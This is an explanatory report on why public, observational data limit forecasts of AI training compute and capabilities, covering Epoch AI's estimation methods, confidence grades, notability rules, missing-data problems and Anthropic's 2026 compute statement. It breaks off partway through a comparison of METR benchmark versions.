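# The limits of observational data in forecasting AI compute and capabilities

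## What these forecasts use as evidence

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) predict, usually with a date and often with a probability, how large future AI models will be, what they will be able to do, and how the companies that build them will behave. Regulators are among those who want such forecasts. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models above a fixed amount of computation, so it matters to the regulator whether thirty or three hundred models will be above that threshold in 2028. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the US research organisation RAND, sorts forecasting methods into expert surveys, prediction markets, models built around computing power, and direct extrapolation of trends. The last two use published figures about past models.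 Surveys and markets presumably depend on the same figures indirectly, since the participants have seen them.

The figures these forecasts use come from papers, press releases, leaks, test scores and remarks in interviews, and nobody designed them for forecasting. Statisticians call such data observational because developers chose what to do and publish, and no one assigned compute, methods or tests to allow comparison.

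### Compute, capability and behaviour

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual additions and multiplications of decimal numbers, in a model's final training run. Research compute also includes the earlier experiments and unreleased models, and outsiders know much less about it. A frontier model is one that was among the largest by training compute when it was released. The cut-off varies. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps the largest public database of AI models, used the running top ten in its 2024 trend analysis, while the headline figure in its *Trends in AI* (2026) covers the top five.

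Capability means what a model can do, measured in practice by its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Forecasters usually want a single number. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks, using a statistical model of how hard each item is. The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task at which a fitted curve predicts that a model will succeed a stated share of the time, usually half. Task length is the time a skilled human needs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple capability forecast. On its scale the frontier gains 0.55 units a year, so it would gain 1.65 units in three years and reach a score of about 4.4 by October 2028. Algorithmic progress links compute to capability. It is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

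Forecasters also predict how much developers will spend, what they will train and release, and what they will disclose. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 (a 90% interval). They assumed, among other things, that 40% of all AI compute goes into training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead varied its assumptions about developers' choices. It projects 61 to 528 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, depending on how much developers invest in the largest run and how many models they release, overall and near the frontier. Developers also choose what to disclose. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have published its computing capacity over several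 years in terms of electrical power.

### One forecast, from the record to a date

In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), for example, participants give the probability that someone will have trained a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before 1 June 2027. The question opened in September 2025.

In practice, forecasters begin by downloading Epoch AI's database of more than 3,500 models. Epoch AI finds these models through academic publications, press releases, news reports and a weekly automated search. It flags a model as notable if the model advanced the state of the art, drew many citations, had over a million monthly users, cost more than a million dollars or was historically important.

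Each model then needs a compute figure, which some developers publish. For the others, Epoch AI estimates it from the architecture and training data, or from the hardware and the length of the run, and labels the estimate by its likely error: within a factor of 3 ("Confident"), 10 ("Likely") or 30 ("Speculative"). These estimates can rest on little evidence. Epoch AI's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, derives from comments by its developer, Anthropic, suggesting that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

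Next comes the fit. The usual choice is a log-linear trend, a straight line through the logarithm of compute:

log₁₀ C(t) = a + b·t

Here C(t) is the compute of a frontier model released at time t in years, a is the starting level and b is the number of factors of ten gained each year. The yearly growth factor is g = 10ᵇ, and the doubling time in months is 12 × log 2 ÷ log g. *Trends in AI* puts growth for frontier language models since 2020 at 5× per year, which makes b about 0.7 and the doubling time 12 × 0.301 ÷ 0.699, or 5.2 months. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6× per year, or a doubling time between 6 and 4.6 months. A capability forecast follows the same steps with a score in place of compute, except that the ECI trend is linear in the score itself, so each year adds a fixed number of points instead of multiplying the score.

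The forecaster extends the trend line to get a date. When the question opened, the largest model on record was xAI's Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold is twice that. At 5× growth per year, someone should have crossed it in early 2026, more than a year before the deadline.

Extensions of this kind have a decent record. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis included a backtest, which applies a forecasting method to past data only and compares the forecast with what happened next. Growth of 4× to 5× per year from GPT-3 (3 × 10²³ FLOP, May 2020) gives between 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵. But this test is generous, because the growth rates came from data that included GPT-4. Using only data available before GPT-3, Epoch AI found rates between roughly 3× and 7× per year, which give projections for March 2023 that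 differ by about a factor of ten.

The forecast for the 10²⁷ threshold has held up less well. Epoch AI's summary, which links to polling data from July 2026, still names Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Part of the delay may come from starting the forecast at a single model. If Grok 4 was a factor of three above the fitted line, the line needs another eight months to catch up. Growth in the largest training runs may also have slowed, or a developer may have trained such a model and revealed too little for Epoch AI to estimate its compute. The record is not enough to distinguish these explanations, yet the question will be resolved from the same record, using developers' statements or, failing those, Epoch AI's estimates at any confidence level. Grok 4 is a factor of two below the threshold, which is within the factor of three that Epoch AI allows even for its most reliable estimates.

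### The experiment nobody can afford

Designed data come from a study in which the investigator chooses what to vary, what to measure and how to measure it. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), an audit of the public record, gives the Pythia suite of language models as an example. Pythia's developers fed in the training data in a fixed order and saved many intermediate versions of the models. Records of frontier releases don't come from a study designed in this way.

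For the questions behind AI forecasts, the ideal study would train many frontier models and decide by lot how much compute each one gets and which methods it uses. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, write the quantity that such a study would estimate as

τ = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

The training recipe, ψ, consists of the architecture, the data and everything else the developer controls. The treatment, a, is a change to that recipe, such as using ten times the compute. The outcome is y(a) with the change and y(∅) without it, and E is the average over random variation between runs. Because a lottery decides which runs get the change, the two groups do not differ systematically in anything else. This property is called exchangeability, and the rest of this part describes ways to lose it or the data needed to check it.

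Nobody can afford this kind of experiment at the frontier. One run takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and König and colleagues write that developers work at a scale where they can train a model only once. Even a small experiment comparing two training recipes at three levels of compute, with five repeats each, would need thirty runs, ten of them at the top level. If the top level matched Grok 4's compute, those ten runs would use ten times the compute of the largest known run, and the developer would knowingly use half of it on the recipe it believes to be worse.

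Forecasters work with training runs that developers made for their own reasons. A confounder is a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome and so creates a misleading association. Calendar time is a confounder in AI data. Newer models have newer architectures and need less compute to reach a given benchmark score, but over the same years developers also tuned their training data towards benchmark tasks, so some of the improvement attributed to architecture may come from the data. Selection bias is error that arises because the cases in the data differ systematically from those left out. It occurs when developers test many private variants of a model on a leaderboard and publish only the best score.

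Compute is an endogenous choice, meaning that developers set it in response to things the analyst cannot see. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas on the need to be sure that the algorithms are right before committing to a large run. If developers follow that advice, they use their biggest runs for the training recipes that already looked best, so a comparison of large and small runs mixes the effect of compute with the effect of a good recipe.

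The data also have gaps. Donald Rubin's 1976 classification, which Stef van Buuren explains in *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, sorts missing data by what affects the chance that a value is missing.

- Values are missing completely at random if the chance of a gap is the same for every case, as if Epoch AI's staff lost entries by lottery.
- They are missing at random if the chance depends only on things the analyst has recorded: closed models, whose developers keep the trained parameters private, might lack compute figures more often than open ones, but equally often for large and small runs.
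- They are missing not at random if the chance depends on the missing value itself, as when a developer withholds a compute figure because the run was unusually large.

An analyst can correct for the first two kinds of missing data with standard methods. Correcting for the third requires outside information about why the values are missing. An analyst cannot tell from the observed data which kind is present, because the test would require the missing values. In Costa's sample, 19 of 27 closed systems lack a compute figure. Costa judges the gaps "unlikely to be ignorable" because disclosure varies with the developer, the period and whether the model is open.

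### What the line assumes

Forecasters who extend a trend line through released models assume, whether or not they say so, that the recorded models represent the rest, that the measure keeps its meaning over time, that the errors are independent of one another, and that whatever drove past growth will continue.

Kumar and Manning acknowledge that their data, Epoch AI's notable models, under-represent smaller models, so they treat their medians as leaning towards a lower bound. They also left 2024 out of the fit, because recent models reach the database months late. Epoch AI's own projection of model counts covers only models that would qualify for its database. This avoids the need to assume that recorded models represent the rest, but a regulator still has to deal with the models that wouldn't qualify.

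Changes in what a measure means over time are mostly a problem for capability data. Costa treats a benchmark score as the joint result of the model, the test version, the prompting method, the computing time allowed for answers, the scoring procedure and the date. If later models on a trend line were given a revised test or more computing time to answer, part of the slope comes from the change in test conditions.

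Errors in this field are rarely independent, because compute estimates are based on one another. Epoch AI reasons that Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably took about as much compute as GPT-4, that Sonnet 4 may be a scaled-up version of it, and that Opus 4 must be larger than 3.5 Sonnet. If the GPT-4 figure is wrong, the others probably are too. Capability data have the same problem, since 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit come from one METR measurement programme. Confidence intervals shrink as data accumulate because independent errors partly cancel, but shared errors do not. A shared error of constant size shifts the whole trend line without changing the growth rate, while one that grows over time biases the growth rate in a way the confidence interval does not reflect.

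Epoch AI wrote in 2024 that 4–5× yearly growth in training compute would probably hold in the near future "absent new bottlenecks or large breakthroughs". That is a large condition, because part of the growth comes from longer training runs, which cannot continue indefinitely. Epoch AI broke the trend into yearly growth of 1.41× in chip speed, 1.69× in the number of chips and 1.53× in the length of training runs. It argues that runs beyond about nine months stop making economic sense, and expects frontier language models, whose run length has grown 1.4× per year since 2020, to reach that limit around 2027. If run length then stopped growing, 5× yearly growth in compute would fall to about 3.6×, a doubling every 6.5 months, unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

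### Predicting and explaining

*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2011) distinguishes two uses of statistical models that researchers often conflate: identifying causes and predicting new observations. A purely predictive forecast can use the date as its only input. The date doesn't cause AI progress, but in the historical data it is correlated with the factors that do, including chip supply, budgets, algorithms and developers' confidence. As long as these factors keep moving together, the forecast can be accurate despite the confounding, and the forecaster doesn't need to know which of them matter. Gaps and selection in the data can still cause errors, because a forecast can be right about the models in the database and wrong about the rest.

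The trends behind these forecasts can change quickly. According to *Trends in AI*, the combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing by roughly 6× per year in 2023 and has grown by about 2.5× per year since 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that a capabilities forecast made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low. All the models that advanced the frontier after October 2024 were reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before answering. *Trends in AI* now puts ECI growth at 14 points a year since reasoning models were introduced, compared with 6 for models without that ability. A line fitted to earlier models has no variable for a new training method, so it could not have predicted the change. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists a turn in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of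 research itself as the most credible causes of the next break in trend. Estimating how much any of these would change the trend requires some knowledge of causes.

Forecasts also need causal evidence when someone plans to change the conditions on purpose. Sarma and colleagues observe that knowing an event has a 20% chance gives a decision-maker little help in judging whether a given action would change that chance. A government considering a cap on training compute wants to know how much the cap would slow capability growth. Among released models, compute rose alongside better algorithms, different data and later release dates. A line fitted to those models may predict the next release quite well and still not show how much of the gain would have come without the extra compute.

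## How a training compute figure is produced

The developers of most recent frontier models have not published their training compute. Epoch AI lists 33 models that it thinks were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. It cites a figure from the developer's announcement for only one of them, Inflection-2. It rates nine of its estimates as high-precision. For eight models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3, it gives no number, only its reasons for listing them.

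*Estimation*, part of the documentation for Epoch AI's database, gives Epoch AI's rules for estimating training compute. Epoch AI uses the developer's own figure if there is one. Otherwise, it prefers to count the operations implied by the model's design and training data. If it can't do that, it estimates compute from the hardware used, and if it knows little about the hardware either, it may infer compute from benchmark scores.

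### Figures from developers, designs and hardware

A developer's figure is usually easy to use, though it can depend on someone else's estimate. Inflection reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI never published GPT-4's compute, so Epoch AI applied the 40% to its own GPT-4 estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and got 8.4 × 10²⁴. It then raised the figure to 1.0 × 10²⁵, the amount used for Inflection-2, because Inflection-2.5 does better than Inflection-2 on a range of benchmarks. The adjustment seems reasonable, but without it the model would not be on the list.

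Counting operations needs two facts about a model: how many parameters it has (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it processed in training. For a dense transformer, the standard design for language models in its basic form, the rule is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, counting repeated passes over the same data. The 6 comes from the arithmetic on each token. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, which is 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, which adds 4. Epoch AI's figure for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, comes from its parameter count and dataset size. With 405 billion parameters, it corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens.

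The rule is approximate even with good inputs. For the original 2017 transformer, Epoch AI's layer-by-layer calculation gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the rule, using the model's 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens, gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, or 37% more. Most of the excess comes from the tables that turn words into numbers, which hold parameters but need almost no arithmetic. Mixture-of-experts models need a bigger correction. They use only some of their parameters on each token, so N has to be the number of active parameters, which outsiders often don't know.

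The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chip's peak speed and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the run achieved. Epoch AI's worked example is the largest version of ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI described in 2020. OpenAI reported about 2,500 V100-days, meaning the equivalent of 2,500 of Nvidia's V100 chips running for a day. It did not report the number format or the utilisation. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, for which the V100's peak is 125 teraFLOP (125 × 10¹² operations) per second, and 30% utilisation:

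2,500 days × 86,400 s/day × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

At 50% utilisation the same chip-time gives 1.35 × 10²² FLOP, two-thirds more. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large distributed runs at 30% to 50%, so the choice of rate alone should not cause much more error than this. Epoch AI prefers counting operations because that method does not require assuming a utilisation rate. The number format can cause a larger error. MedBERT's developers reported training the medical language model for a week on one V100, but not the number format or whether they used the chip's faster tensor cores. Epoch AI says these details could change the estimate by a factor of four.

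For Mistral Large, Epoch AI had only the cost of training, so it divided that cost by a cloud provider's rental price to get chip-time. For GPT-4.5, it had neither a cost nor a chip count from OpenAI. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, that the run used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for between 90 and 165 days. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit numbers. Multiplying the low estimates together at 30% utilisation gives about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and multiplying the high estimates at 50% gives about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This range is somewhat too wide, because the extremes are unlikely to all occur together.

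### Compute inferred from benchmark scores

Epoch AI's figure for Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024, is 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It comes from the model's test scores. The procedure, called imputation, starts with models whose compute is on record and their scores on benchmarks such as MMLU and GPQA, two sets of exam-style questions. For each benchmark Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve, s = f(C), that gives the expected score s for training compute C. It then reads the curve backwards. A model with unknown compute and score s gets the estimate

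Ĉ = f⁻¹(s)

Epoch AI repeats this for every available benchmark and takes the median.

The method depends on the new model being about as compute-efficient as the models used to fit the curve. Epoch AI therefore fitted the curves only to models at least as compute-efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It did not impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other imputed models, because improved algorithms would have made its compute look larger than it was. It also left out reasoning models, whose scores depend partly on the extra compute they use while answering.

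To measure the error, Epoch AI held out models with known compute one at a time and imputed each one's compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. Five of the seven estimates in its published table are too high. The largest error is for DeepSeek-V2, which was estimated at 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP but actually used 1.0 × 10²⁴. Efficient training is a likelier explanation than chance, because the method can only account for a good score by raising its compute estimate.

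The held-out models were open ones from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, while the models that need imputed figures are mostly closed, so the error for Claude 3 Opus could be larger. GPT-4.5 allows a rough check on a closed model. Epoch AI lists it at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in a group of models with imputed figures. That is below the entire range given by the hardware method, so imputation can err in both directions.

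Imputed figures also cause a problem for anyone studying how compute relates to capability. If an analyst adds Claude 3 Opus to a plot of benchmark scores against compute, its point will fall on or near the curve however much compute Anthropic used, because its compute estimate came from that curve. Even if Anthropic had used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and much better methods, the plot would still show the model at 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a score roughly typical for that amount. Adding more imputed models makes the fit look tighter and the confidence interval narrower without adding any information about compute. Estimates of algorithmic progress would also be distorted, because the imputation counts any gain in efficiency as extra compute.

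Epoch AI's documentation says that analyses of benchmarks and compute should exclude imputed compute estimates, and its database has a field for the estimation method so that users can filter them out. The filter works for Claude 3 Opus. Analysts have to use more judgement with Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Mistral Large 2, for which Epoch AI combined imputation with evidence about hardware. Excluding the imputed models also removes closed frontier models in particular, which leaves a sample of developers who disclose more.

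### Confidence grades

Epoch AI grades its training compute estimates as Confident, Likely or Speculative, with 90% confidence intervals of a factor of 3, 10 and 31 respectively.

An estimate is Confident if the developer reported the figure or everything needed to calculate it. It is also Confident if Epoch AI had to assume only the utilisation, which the ImageGPT arithmetic suggests is reasonable. More missing details, like those for MedBERT, can lower the estimate to Likely. Speculative estimates rely almost entirely on credible ranges for things nobody reported, such as the training time and the hardware. Epoch AI's example is GPT-4, for which it relied on second-hand reporting. Its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP uses different labels and puts GPT-4 in the "low-precision" group, one step above speculative.

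The grade covers the parameter count and dataset size as well as compute, and it reflects the least certain of them, so a firm compute figure can carry a poor grade. The error bands are also the same for every model with a given grade. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, graded Speculative, which implies an interval from about 5 × 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁷, but its notes on the model give a probable range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. A forecaster who takes the grade literally would have to allow that Opus 4 might be below 10²⁵ FLOP or above 10²⁷, although the notes make both unlikely.

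### Which computation to count

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good attempts, to teach it skills such as writing code or solving science problems. Epoch AI's compute field covers pretraining, including that of any base model the developer built on, while fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) goes in a separate column. Reinforcement learning could fit either category. It used little compute when these rules were simple to apply, but outsiders know little about how much it uses now. For OpenAI's o1 and o3 series, Epoch AI allowed for anything between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute.

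Epoch AI does not adjust for number format, so it counts an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 16-bit numbers, although the 8-bit operation takes less chip-time. Nvidia's H800 chip peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit numbers and 1.51 × 10¹⁵ in 8-bit. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation therefore appears to use 1.5 times as much compute for the same chip-time.

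A developer can train a small model on text generated by a larger one, which raises the question of whether to count the larger model's compute. Epoch AI counts the compute of a base model that becomes part of the new one, but has no stated rule for a model that only supplied training data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but few developers disclose this much.

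Most of a developer's research compute falls outside the final run however one draws these lines. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies:

| Company | R&D compute spending | Period | Share spent on final runs | Source of the spending figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | 9.6% | Press reports on documents for investors |
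| MiniMax | $141 million | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | 22.6% | Stock market listing documents |
| Z.ai | $216 million | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | 12.3% | Stock market listing documents |

The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and models that the companies never released.

The OpenAI figure is the least direct. Epoch AI took it from reports in The Information and The New York Times about documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the total research cost $2 billion and the overall total $5 billion. If it had assumed three years, the overall total would be $6 billion and the final-run share 8%.

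MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending to the models it released about a quarter later. They took the FLOP for those models mostly from Epoch AI's database and converted it to dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They assumed $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and 15% to 35% utilisation in pretraining. This utilisation range is lower than Epoch AI's usual one because the H800 has slower memory and connections than the H100. For reinforcement learning, the utilisation range is 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. Each run of their simulation used one price and one utilisation rate for all models, since both depend mainly on the market and the period. This is sensible because drawing separate values for each model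 would have let shared errors cancel out.

Much of the difference between MiniMax and the others comes from one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that it cost between $5 million and $51 million to train, with a median of $18 million. Leaving out the Hailuo family lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2%, but this is too low because they could not also remove Hailuo's experiments from the total. Z.ai's share is probably too high because its disclosed spending covers fees to outside compute providers but not research on its own hardware.

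All these shares are of spending. The final run's share of FLOP is probably higher, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, with time lost to failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If OpenAI's final runs had achieved 40% utilisation and everything else 20%, their 9.6% of spending would be about 17.5% of the FLOP, still a minority. Three companies are too few to show how the share changes over time or with a company's position, and a forecaster needs to know both to estimate total research compute from the size of final runs.

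### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates of a closed developer's compute. In it, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining loss figures, which track how well its models predict text, and commented on compute. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the article says that Anthropic's frontier models for the most part used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that "in many cases they used considerably less".

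Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, clarified on X that the statement is about "most of the Claude models we released this year", including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities. He added that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. The statement therefore applies only to models released between January and early December 2026. It excludes models from 2025 or earlier, including Claude Opus 4, so it neither confirms nor refutes Epoch AI's 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Opus 4. It also excludes unreleased models. Kaplan's charts include three of these, from August, September and November, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, notes that the November model scores well above Anthropic's best released one.

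The word "most" allows exceptions, and Anthropic has not named them. Vladimir Nesov, who posts compute estimates on LessWrong, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with more than 10²⁶ FLOP for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models of 2026, and probably for Opus 5.5 too. He expects the models under the limit to include some of the smaller Opus versions, probably 4.5 to 4.8.

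Those smaller models are where an outside guess was furthest off. Nesov had put the Opus 4 series at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 8-bit numbers, using what it should cost Anthropic to run the models as one guide to their size. After the statement Nesov revised several assumptions at once: 16-bit numbers, lower utilisation when the model is serving users, 450 billion active parameters where the earlier guess had 650 billion, and 60 training tokens per active parameter where it had 120. Putting both versions through the counting rule shows how much these choices matter:

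6 × (650 × 10⁹) × (120 × 650 × 10⁹) = 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

6 × (450 × 10⁹) × (60 × 450 × 10⁹) = 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Both sets of assumptions look plausible, but they differ by a factor of four. The public evidence available before December was not enough to determine which was closer.

Guesses about Mythos are higher still. An estimate on LessWrong, under *my picture of the present in ai*, started from 300 megawatts of computing power, or about 200,000 H100 chips. Running these for three months at 40% utilisation in 8-bit numbers gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the final estimate is about 10²⁷. Anthropic could plausibly have done a run of this size, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reasoned from Mythos Preview's jump in capability that larger training compute was a likely factor. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify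 to human research and withheld the details. If Mythos is one of the exceptions, both guesses could still be right.

Anthropic had given outsiders some reason to expect large training runs. Early in 2025 it told Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who had just written about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that it was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger (Mollick, quoted in Willison 2025). Epoch AI estimates that 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so later models could have used several times as much compute and still have been at or near 10²⁶ FLOP.

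McCandlish's explanation is that algorithms have improved faster than outsiders assumed. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, another Chinese report, McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, while acknowledging that Anthropic cannot see their figures. If this is right, imputation will tend to overstate the compute of Claude models, as it probably did for DeepSeek-V2. The curve comes from other developers' models, so Anthropic's efficiency would appear as extra compute in the estimate.

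According to 机器之心, Kaplan expects that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it. The spending shares at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai are consistent with this view. A forecast of the largest training run could therefore be correct and still be a poor guide to which developer has the most compute or the best model.

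The statement is hard to use in a database because Epoch AI needs a value for each model, and Anthropic has given only an upper limit for an unnamed majority of its models. Nobody outside the company can tell whether a typical 2026 Claude model used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP or a fifth of that. To apply the limit to Opus 4.8, for example, an analyst has to guess that it is one of the models Anthropic meant. The limit of 10²⁶ FLOP is also the threshold that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use to define frontier models, and Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering that threshold to 10²⁵.

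## Which models the public record contains and which it leaves out

To enter Epoch AI's database, a model must have reliable documentation, include a component that learns, and have actually been trained. Epoch AI can't include models that developers never mention or estimate their compute, which makes it harder to measure how fast developers progress internally. Epoch AI aims to add prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months. When a developer releases several sizes of one model, Epoch AI prefers the version that used the most compute.

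### The notability rule

Many analyses use only the models that Epoch AI marks as notable. A model needs to meet just one of the criteria, which cover citations, cost, users, state-of-the-art results and historical importance. The citation threshold is now 5,000. The cost threshold is $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher. Epoch AI's staff can also add a model that they judge equally notable for another reason.

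*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, which used small models to study how performance changes with scale, is Epoch AI's example of a paper that meets none of the inclusion criteria. The study was a planned comparison, so the criteria can exclude the kind of evidence that frontier releases don't provide.

The citation rule disadvantages recent models. A paper usually needs years to collect 5,000 citations, so even an influential model from this year will rarely qualify that way. Some developers also publish nothing to cite. Meta, for example, released no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Epoch AI has also raised the citation threshold over time. Its *Epoch Database Guide*, an older manual for contributors, set the threshold at 1,000 and had no cost criterion. Epoch AI's overview page still gives 1,000, and its changelog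 has no entry for the change. The set of notable models may therefore differ between an old download and a new one because the criteria changed.

The older and newer parts of the record therefore contain different kinds of model. Cheap academic models from the 2010s could qualify once their papers became famous. Recent models have to qualify through cost, users or benchmark results, and at least the cost criterion favours large training runs, so a line fitted to all notable models will probably be too steep. Fits to the top five or ten models by compute mostly avoid this problem, because runs that large easily meet the cost criterion if Epoch AI can estimate their cost.

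Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical report that uses Epoch AI's data on notable models, counts 87 such models from industry in 2025 and one from academia. Few universities can pay for a frontier training run, but some academic papers from 2025 may not have had time to qualify as notable. The report's total for 2025 is 95 notable models, down from 98 in 2024. The data come from February 2026, so later additions could easily reverse that small fall.

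Epoch AI also publishes the larger database without the notability filter. In late November 2026, it held 3,731 models, 1,128 of them marked as notable. The filter matters most for models well below the frontier. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP, and only 156 of them were notable. The unfiltered database is still not a representative sample. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), the additional entries include models that staff found while researching algorithmic progress or AI for biology, so they partly reflect what Epoch AI chose to study.

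### Dropping the rule for Chinese models

Epoch AI dropped the notability rule when it compared compute growth in China with growth elsewhere, because Chinese models were historically less likely to qualify as notable. One of the largest models in China can still trail the best American models on every benchmark.

Epoch AI used a January 2025 snapshot to find the ten largest models at each point in time from China and from elsewhere. It kept the language and multimodal ones, which left 49 models from China and 60 from elsewhere. Since late 2021, compute had grown 2.9× per year in China and 4.8× elsewhere. These figures depend on how Epoch AI chose its trend lines. Choosing purely by a standard statistical score that penalises complexity would have given 3.5× and 4.3×, and would have cut the time China needed to reach the other group's current level from two years to one and a half. Chinese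 compute grew more slowly under either choice, but the size of the difference is much less certain.

The data still has gaps for both Chinese and American models. Epoch AI says its coverage of Chinese models may be worse because its staff find it harder to discover models in Chinese-language sources, though it expects this to matter little at the frontier. For American models, it had to impute compute for 11 models of particular interest, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but adding them barely changed the results. Stanford HAI more cautiously says that the comparison for recent years cannot be fully substantiated, because American developers have not directly reported their compute.

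### Costa's audit

Costa set out in 2026 to forecast capability milestones from public data and found that too few models had both a compute figure and a capability score. The resulting audit covers 62 systems released up to 12 August 2026. Of these, 27 are closed and 35 are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters. Costa looked for an estimate of training compute, mostly from Epoch AI, and a 50% time horizon from METR. The totals imply this breakdown:

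| Systems | Compute and time horizon | Compute only | Time horizon only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed (27) | 7 | 1 | 19 |
| Open-weight (35) | 0 | 35 | 0 |

The sample has only seven systems that can be used to study how time horizon changes with compute, and all are closed. None is from 2026, because every closed 2026 release in the sample lacks a compute figure. Costa adds that the seven come from a narrow period and were not chosen to represent different developers or architectures.

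Most open developers don't fully disclose their compute. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of pretraining documentation, examined 41 open-weight or fully open-source releases and found that only two met its criterion for reporting the compute of the final run. Of the 41, 37 met the criterion for data size, and anyone can count the parameters of a model they have downloaded. Epoch AI can use those two numbers to estimate training compute with the 6 × N × D rule, but for closed models it often has neither number.

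Costa also tested whether scores stay comparable when a benchmark changes. METR revised its time-horizon test from version 1.0 to version 1.1, and seven systems have scores on both. Costa fitted

log₂(new horizon) = α + β × log₂(old horizon)

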